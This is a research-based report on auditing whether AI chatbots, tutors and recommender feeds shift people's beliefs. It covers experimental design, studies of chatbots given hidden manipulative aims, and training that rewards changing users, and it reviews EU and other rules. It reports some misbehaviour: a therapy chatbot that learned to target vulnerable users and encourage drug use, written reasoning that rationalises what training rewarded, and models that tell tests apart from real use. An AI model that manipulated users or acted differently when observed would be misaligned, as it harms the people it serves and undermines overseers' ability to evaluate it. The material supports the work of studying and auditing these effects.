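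The last row matters because a small average shift can include serious harm to a few people, such as the 2% of simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target. If a system shifted 2% of real users by one standard deviation and left everyone else alone, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations. An auditor who could recruit only the vulnerable users would need about 16 per group instead of 39,200. It therefore helps to name the groups most at risk beforehand. An auditor who searches for them afterwards and checks 20 unaffected groups has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

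A randomised experiment also measures an AI's effect only relative to what the comparison group receives. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had told to argue for one side. The others read cards that were also one-sided. The studies therefore measure how much more a one-sided conversation influences people than one-sided reading does, and the conversation's total influence could be larger. On health, one version of the chatbot was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing views.

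### Measuring the learner

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs by asking 1,035 people to choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rate a related statement from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. In some versions of the experiment, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as promoting high-risk investments. When the aim was harmful, the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high.

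Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points regardless of direction, but the net change was only about 3 points. People rarely mark exactly the same place on a slider twice, so an auditor who reported the 15.7 would be counting random variation as influence. A better method is to record the direction of each change and subtract the change in a comparison group.

An auditor needs to rate confidence separately, because someone can hold the same opinion as before but be much surer of it. Behaviour needs measuring too, because a questionnaire about beliefs alone can give the wrong impression. The Gemini studies asked people whether they would sign a petition or give up part of a promised bonus. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to agree to such actions than those in the other countries, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

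An auditor can also ask people for their reasons and for the best argument against their view, then have the answers scored by graders who don't know which people used the system. This can show whether people learned new arguments or only a new conclusion. It is weaker evidence of what changed their minds, since people often can't tell.

The auditor can separate a preference shift from a change in belief by giving both groups the same facts afterwards. Suppose the group that used a feed wants the government to give crime a higher priority than the other group does. If the difference disappears once everyone sees the same crime figures, it probably came from different beliefs about crime. If it remains, the feed may have changed what its users care about, or they may distrust the figures.

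The hardest thing to measure is whether a system changed how people respond to evidence. In an artificial task with known probabilities, an auditor can calculate the correct response. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely, and then sees evidence three times as likely if the claim is false, should drop to about 44%. Real disputes have no such standard, but an auditor can still compare the system's users with people who haven't used it. Everyone reads one good source for the system's position and one against it, and rates the claim after each. If the users respond normally to the first source but hardly at all to the second, they have acquired the habit of discounting opposing evidence, which separates indoctrination from ordinary error.

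Finally, people should take some tests weeks later without the AI. Shen and colleagues collected their last ratings right after the conversation, so their results don't show whether any of the changes lasted.

### What transcripts and logs leave out

An auditor can learn little about a system's effects by searching its conversations for manipulative language, though this would be far easier than measuring the effects directly. Shen and colleagues applied nine scores from earlier detection tools to their conversations. The best had a correlation of 0.137 with how far people's ratings moved, and the other eight were close to zero. The test was a little unfair to the tools because it counted moves away from the chatbot's aim as well as towards it. But the Gemini studies also suggest that manipulative language is a poor guide to a system's effects. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative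 tactics, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. Yet on policy the two versions didn't differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or actions.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes, perhaps because people noticed the appeals. A transcript without such appeals isn't evidence that nobody changed. Transcripts are still worth checking, since a tutor that tries to frighten students is behaving badly even if it fails.

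Logs from recommender systems may not record what users saw or how their preferences changed. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited six months of records from a mobile news app, covering 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. Among clicks on days with a recorded list of recommendations, 11.3% were on an article in that day's list, compared with 9.1% expected if the lists had been drawn at random from the same day's candidate articles. Many clicks came from headlines, search and other parts of the app. The records don't show whether a user actually saw a recommended article, or whether the recommendation came before the click. They also hold only each user's latest stated preferences, so an auditor couldn't use them to measure how those preferences had changed.

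Park also shows how easily an audit can exaggerate how narrowly people read. Fifty recommendations will usually cover more topics than five clicks, even if the reader clicks at random. The gap shrank when Park compared equal numbers of articles, although the clicks were still more concentrated than the recommendations.

An auditor without access to logs can create accounts and see how a recommender responds. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models play users who tried to steer recommenders towards chosen items. After 200 rounds, the best method had reached only about 55% of the items. The recommenders were built on public film and shopping data, so the figure may not hold for a live platform. An auditor could use the same technique to test exit, by having an account with a long history of sports clips try to get a feed without them.

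### Searching with simulated learners

Auditors can fit a simulated learner to human data, train a program to steer it, and test the most effective strategies on volunteers, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with their choice task. They need the simulation because they can't try thousands of strategies on people, and some would be too harmful to try at all.

The final test on people will catch a strategy that works only on the simulated learner, but it will miss one that works only on people, because the search will have discarded it before any volunteer could face it. An auditor can reduce the risk of missing such strategies by using several different simulated learners and by testing some strategies from other sources, such as user complaints.

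The errors can be large. Shen and colleagues gave four language models each conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, so the predictions were somewhat informative. But their typical error was 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average change for everyone would have done almost as well. One model, Llama-3.1-70B, overestimated the change by 2.8 points on average, nearly as much as the net change itself. These models were given real people's replies, whereas a simulated learner has to generate them.

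Simulated users can also change how the steerer behaves. Gemini used more manipulative tactics with simulated people than with real ones. This is a reason to be cautious about tools such as MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, which generates conversations and scores the AI's behaviour in them. These tools can compare many models quickly, but they involve no real person whose beliefs could change.

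The results of market-wide simulations may depend on what researchers assume people would do on their own. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found that recommenders made each simulated shopper's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on fewer products. When these shoppers ignored the recommender, 80% of the options they considered were popular products or things they had bought before. With this conservative baseline, a recommender can easily seem to broaden people's tastes. The finding still suggests measuring both the range of each person's interests and the similarity between people in real audits, because a system could widen every individual's interests while making everyone more alike.

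### Testing whether training rewards changing people

An experiment on users can show that a system changed them, but not whether its training rewarded the change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, designed small tests for this. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a program's score. The incentive is *revealed* if the program would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if the program would not. The program *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

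In one test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it 0.5 points in the current round but loses it 1 in the next, so always cooperating earns 0 a round and always defecting earns −0.5. The program's training counts only the current round's payoff, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to increase its payoff by changing its own future circumstances, as a content feed might by changing its user.

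Programs with ordinary training almost always passed. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each copy still counted only the current round, but copies that had been cooperating were in a better position when the researchers compared scores, so the selection favoured them. Even without this selection, a standard Q-learner failed in three runs out of five.

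An auditor who read only the reward formula would have passed all these programs. Companies also select among versions of a feed, so an auditor has to test the whole process, including how the company chooses which version to release.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves the copies between environments so that each inherits the results of another's choices. It largely worked in the small tests but failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made predictions more accurate and also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weak version of a system may miss what a stronger version will learn.

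A language model's written reasoning may not reveal whether its training gave it an incentive to manipulate users. Williams and colleagues let their trained chatbots write private notes before replying. Some notes were consistent with a plan to manipulate the user, but more often they contained rationalizations for whatever the training had rewarded. An auditor can more safely compare copies of the model trained on simulated users whose views can change with copies trained on simulated users whose views are fixed. This can show what training encourages, though not how many real people the system would affect.

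### Telling people the strategy

The DISARM experiment tested what happens when people learn how a chatbot is trying to influence them. The researchers had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that had been instructed to push them towards a harmful belief. For about half of them, an interface interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled each manipulative reply, and people could choose to see the tactic, the exact wording and the hidden aim.

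People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups. The 12-point difference is good evidence that this kind of disclosure prevented most of the influence.

The 78% figure is less certain. The researchers offered people topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people are asked again. If this caused 3 points of the rise in each group, the interface would have removed 12 of the remaining 12.3 points, or 98%. A group that talked to an honest chatbot would have helped to settle this.

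Such a group would also have shown whether the warnings make people reject good advice. The best design assigns people to four groups, which use either an honest or a steering chatbot, with or without warnings. If people discount both chatbots equally when warned, the warnings have produced general distrust. But detecting a difference between two differences takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

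In this experiment the labels came from the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which an auditor of a commercial system probably wouldn't have. The researchers also tried labelling replies from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them hardly more than chance would predict. A disclosure experiment is therefore limited by how well the auditor knows the chatbot's strategy. It also needs a quiz to check that people understood the disclosure.

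### An audit plan for a school tutor

Suppose an education ministry wants to audit an AI tutor that teaches 15-year-olds about the country's civil war. The auditor randomly assigns some classes to study the topic with the tutor, and others to spend the same number of hours on it with a teacher and a textbook. Assigning whole classes is better than assigning individuals because classmates talk to each other. In schools that already use the tutor, the auditor runs a second experiment, withdrawing it from half of the classes.

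Before collecting any data, the ministry has to say how large a shift in students' views of the war would matter. Suppose it chooses 0.12 standard deviations. A result that isn't statistically significant won't show that the tutor's effect is within this limit, because a small experiment can easily miss a larger effect. The auditor should require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie between −0.12 and 0.12. If the tutor has no effect, an experiment needs about 1,460 independent students per group for an 80% chance of showing this.

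Students in the same class aren't independent, so the auditor multiplies that number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of students in a class and ρ is the share of the variation in views that lies between classes. With 25 students and a share of 5%, the multiplier is 2.2. Each group then needs about 3,200 students, or 130 classes. This is large for a school trial but small beside a national programme such as El Salvador's.

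Students complete all of these measures without the AI:

| Measure | When | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of each side's responsibility, with confidence | Before, at the end, and 12 weeks later | A shift towards one side |
| The strongest case for each side | At the end and 12 weeks later | Whether students know both sides' reasons |
| A test of facts | 12 weeks later | Lasting knowledge |
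| New ratings after reading a good source for each side | 12 weeks later | Whether students resist evidence from one side |

The logs should contain every message, the version of the model and the company's instructions to it. Historians who disagree about the war then list 60 important facts, 30 awkward for the government and 30 for the rebels. The auditor counts how many of each the tutor mentioned. If a typical student heard 24 facts awkward for the rebels and 8 awkward for the government, the selection was lopsided even if every sentence was true. The auditor makes the same count for the textbook.

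After the last ratings, half the classes in each group see the count for their own tutor or textbook, take a short quiz on it, and rate the two sides again. Meanwhile, the auditor examines what the tutor's training rewarded and trains copies of the tutor on simulated students, some with opinions that can change and some with opinions that can't.

The ministry also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. One possible rule is:

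| Result | What the auditor has found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The interval lies within ±0.12, and students respond to both sources | No average shift large enough to matter | Pass |
| The interval crosses a limit, for example from −0.02 to 0.20 | Too little information | None until there is a larger trial |
| The interval lies above 0.12, but the facts were balanced, students can argue both sides, and the shift survives disclosure | Influence | Pass, as teaching |
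| The interval lies above 0.12, the facts were lopsided, and disclosure removes at least half of the shift | Influence | Fail, as manipulation |
| Students discount the source that opposes the tutor's emphasis clearly more than the comparison group does | Influence on how they learn | Fail, even if their views barely moved |

A tutor should also fail as a teaching tool if its students know clearly less than the comparison group after 12 weeks. The ministry should apply the same rules to any group it named in advance, such as students with few other sources at home, if the trial includes enough of them.

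The last column can't be derived from the data. Someone who thinks schools should never shift students' political views would also fail the tutor in the third row, while someone who thinks the textbook was biased might welcome the shift. If the government was a party to the war, its ministry is a poor choice to write the rule.

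## What do current rules forbid, and what can auditors see?

A ministry in the European Union would not have to write its rule for an AI tutor from nothing, because the EU's AI Act already bans some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who markets, supplies or uses an AI system, and it has four main elements:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
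- **Distortion:** the techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
- **Impaired decision:** they appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
- **Harm:** the result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

All four must be present, with a plausible causal link between them. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so large, the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recommend a narrow reading of the ban. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

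### How the Commission reads the ban

The Commission's account of subliminal techniques includes images that flash past too quickly to notice, but also influence on people who don't know how the influence works or what it does to their values and opinions. Alice sees every sports clip in her feed, but she may not know that the feed gains by making her a sports fan. Read literally, the account could therefore cover the feed's technique. However, most of the Commission's examples involve things people can't consciously perceive, and a court might limit the term to those cases.

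A technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission includes systems that pick up manipulation from their training data or learn to game human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist did. It excludes "merely incidental" manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. An authority would need a way to tell the two apart, such as the training comparison in the ministry's audit. The ban can also protect people who notice an influence but can't resist it, like Zaire with her baby adverts.

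Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. A chatbot's accidental errors may not count as deceptive if its maker warned users and built in safeguards. But the Commission limits this exception to systems kept out of sensitive settings, and it names education as one such setting.

The Commission borrows from consumer law to judge distortion. An authority asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it targets. If the system tailors its influence to each person, the authority can consider particular individuals instead. The authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour has already changed. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead consumers if its presentation distorts their decisions, which matters for any tutor or feed that chooses which true facts to show.

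The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It also counts effects that build up over time. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation and thereby distort behaviour in a significantly harmful way. An authority doesn't have to identify a forbidden technique or show that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission's examples include a game that studies each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to keep the child playing compulsively. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability here, because anyone can be lonely,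 but exploiting it could still break Article 5(1)(a).

Applied to cases from earlier sections, the main ban would probably work out like this:

| Case | Forbidden technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A therapy chatbot learns to encourage drug use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An adversary times rewards so that people favour one square | Probably | Yes | No |
| A feed moves its users' political views | Unclear | Hard to prove | Unlikely to qualify |
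| A tutor teaches a civil war through true but lopsided facts | Possibly | Only if students act on their new views | Unlikely to qualify |

Only the first case clearly meets every condition. The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. A year after they took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026).

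### Slow changes that escape the ban

Article 5 protects people's behaviour, but a change in beliefs or preferences may not affect behaviour for years. In 2023, while the Act was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* warned that a system could distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later. It proposed banning the manipulation of preferences directly, but the final Act refers only to behaviour.

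The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by treating interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as part of an impaired decision, and by allowing for harm that takes time to appear. But an authority still has to connect the change to a decision and the decision to a significant harm. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X would probably fail at the last step, because a small change in millions of people's politics doesn't obviously harm any one of them. The Commission considers how many people are affected when it weighs harm, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case.

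The phrase "would not have otherwise taken" also requires a baseline, which the Act doesn't specify. Suppose Bob, after months of conspiracy videos, refuses a vaccine and falls seriously ill. His lawyer would compare him with a Bob who had never used the feed. The company might compare him with a Bob who used a rival feed and found the same videos there. Even if the lawyer wins that point, the company can reply that Bob chose each video himself. The Commission regards personalised recommendations as persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have control over it. But by the time Bob made those choices, the feed would be following preferences it had helped to create.

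*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) makes a similar argument about therapy chatbots. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook doubts that it will prevent harm from months of conversations that each seem insignificant. A chatbot could keep reinforcing someone's low mood without saying anything that looks dangerous in a transcript. Krook also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI would help much, since they can become attached to it anyway, and there is some evidence that such labels increase trust. The Commission's example of the companion app suggests that the law can apply to these cases in principle, but it is difficult to prove what caused the harm when the person was already unwell.

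The harm condition also makes some hidden influence lawful. The Commission says the ban does not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the users benefit. Many philosophers would still call this manipulation, as they would Irving's lie to Tonya. A system can therefore manipulate people and still comply with Article 5, which bans manipulation only when it is seriously harmful.

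Rules outside the EU forbid different things. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It would not cover a chatbot that learned to encourage these things without anyone intending it. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms are broader in one respect, since they forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Neither law directly addresses gradual changes in what someone believes or values.

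### Is an AI tutor high-risk?

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data and provide for human oversight. Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Its education entry covers systems meant for judging what students have learned, including when the results are "used to steer the learning process", according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

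The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this entry only to *summative* evaluation, which contributes to a grade or qualification. They exclude *formative* evaluation, which gives a student feedback along the way. The draft names intelligent tutoring systems among those that should not count as high-risk, although an AI tutor seems to fit the entry's wording, since it judges what a student has understood and chooses the next lesson accordingly.

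| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| A tutor that gives feedback and adjusts its exercises | No |
| A language app that students choose to use, with no recognised certificate | No |
| A learning assistant whose reports help teachers decide grades | Yes |
| A tool that a school uses to place students in beginner or advanced classes | Yes, under a separate entry on levels of education |

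The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the words about steering, because most of the steering in a classroom follows from formative evaluation. The Commission argues that grades and qualifications have a larger effect on a student's future. That argument makes more sense if the main danger is an unfair mark than if it is a false or one-sided picture of the world, which a tutor can give students without grading them. Under the draft, a tutor that taught a slanted history of a civil war would become high-risk if teachers used its reports for grades, but the slant would not affect its classification.

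A different entry covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. It could apply to a tutor that a government designed to win votes, but not to one that produced the same effect by accident.

A system's classification depends on what it is for, so the maker's stated purpose matters. Companies that sell general-purpose chatbots might try to avoid high-risk status by excluding certain uses in their terms of service. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads the draft as making that difficult for a company that also advertises those uses. A company that promotes its chatbot to schools for marking essays therefore probably couldn't avoid high-risk status by forbidding marking in its terms.

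None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), so the exemption for tutors could still change. The bans in Article 5 already apply to every tutor, whatever its risk category.

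### What the rules for platforms add

The EU's Digital Services Act covers feeds more fully than the AI Act does. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those factors. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

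These large platforms have to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create, including those from their recommender systems. The Act's list of risks covers harm to elections, public debate, children and mental well-being. A shift in political views too small to count as significant harm under the AI Act could therefore still belong in a platform's risk assessment, but the platform writes the first assessment itself.

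Independent auditors, whom the platform pays, examine its compliance at least once a year and can demand relevant data. Under Article 40, approved researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks, through a procedure in force since October 2025. Neither route guarantees an experiment. An auditor could confirm that a platform had assessed its effect on public debate without measuring whether anyone's opinion had changed, and a researcher with six months of logs would face the gaps that Park found in the news app's records.

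Enforcement has so far centred on data access and compulsive use. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. The TikTok case is closer to the subject of influence, but it concerns how long people keep watching rather than what they come to believe or want.

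The Digital Services Act is little help with AI tutors sold directly to schools, because they are usually not online platforms. The Commission notes that the AI Act's bans also apply to chatbots and other services from companies outside the platform rules. But the law gives outsiders the best access to data on feeds and no comparable right to data on tutors, which may supply much of what a child learns about a subject.

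### What AI companies promise

AI companies have also set their own rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to the disclosure test. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users towards its own agenda, and count selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as possible ways of doing so. This rule would cover a lopsided lesson on a civil war if the model had an agenda, but it is less clear how the rule applies to a slant that nobody chose.

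In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that call for extra safeguards. The manipulation level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially, with severe harm on a large scale. A tutor that moved students' views slightly would fall far below that level, even if the shift were large enough to fail the ministry's audit.

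These documents state how a model should behave or when a company should worry, but an outsider needs evidence of how the model affects people. Google's nine studies with Gemini are the kind of evidence that would help, although testing a chatbot instructed to argue for one side shows little about how much an ordinary conversation or a term of lessons would influence someone.

The rules are also mostly voluntary. The International AI Safety Report counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and notes that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law. It also says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An auditor checking a tutor against its maker's promises should therefore prefer records of real lessons to test questions.

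### What an auditor of a tutor could obtain today

The audit planned for the ministry needs several kinds of access. An outside auditor in the EU could get some of it now without the company's help.

| What the audit needs | Who can provide it today |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of classes | The ministry and the schools |
| Students' views, knowledge and responses to evidence | Students, with the consent the law requires |
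| Sample lessons | The auditor, through test accounts |
| Every message from real lessons | The school or the company, within data protection law |
| Model version and hidden instructions | The company |
| What the training rewarded | The company |
| Copies of the model to retrain | The company, unless the model's weights are public |

The first three rows are enough for an auditor to find out whether the tutor changed students' views and by how much, but not why. An auditor who found a slant would need the hidden instructions to tell whether the company had asked for it, and details of the training to tell whether the model had been rewarded for it. Public weights would let the auditor run new training experiments, but they don't reveal what the company rewarded in the original training.

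Under the AI Act, a company that decides a system listed in Annex III isn't high-risk must document its reasons before release and give them to the national authorities on request. That provision doesn't give outside auditors the right to request them. This documentation may not even exist for a tutor that gives only formative feedback, because under the draft guidelines such a tutor falls outside Annex III.

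Anyone who finds serious harm, including an auditor, can still complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, which can investigate. Auditors can also study manipulation in the laboratory, because the Commission confirms that the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. But a complaint under Article 5 would need evidence of significant harm, and a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in views of a civil war wouldn't be enough.

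The ministry has more leverage than any outside auditor if it acts before it buys the tutor. It could make the purchase conditional on full logs, notice of every change to the model or its instructions, and a description of what the training rewarded. It could also require the company to run the training comparison under an independent auditor's supervision. Once thousands of schools depend on the tutor, the company has much less reason to agree.
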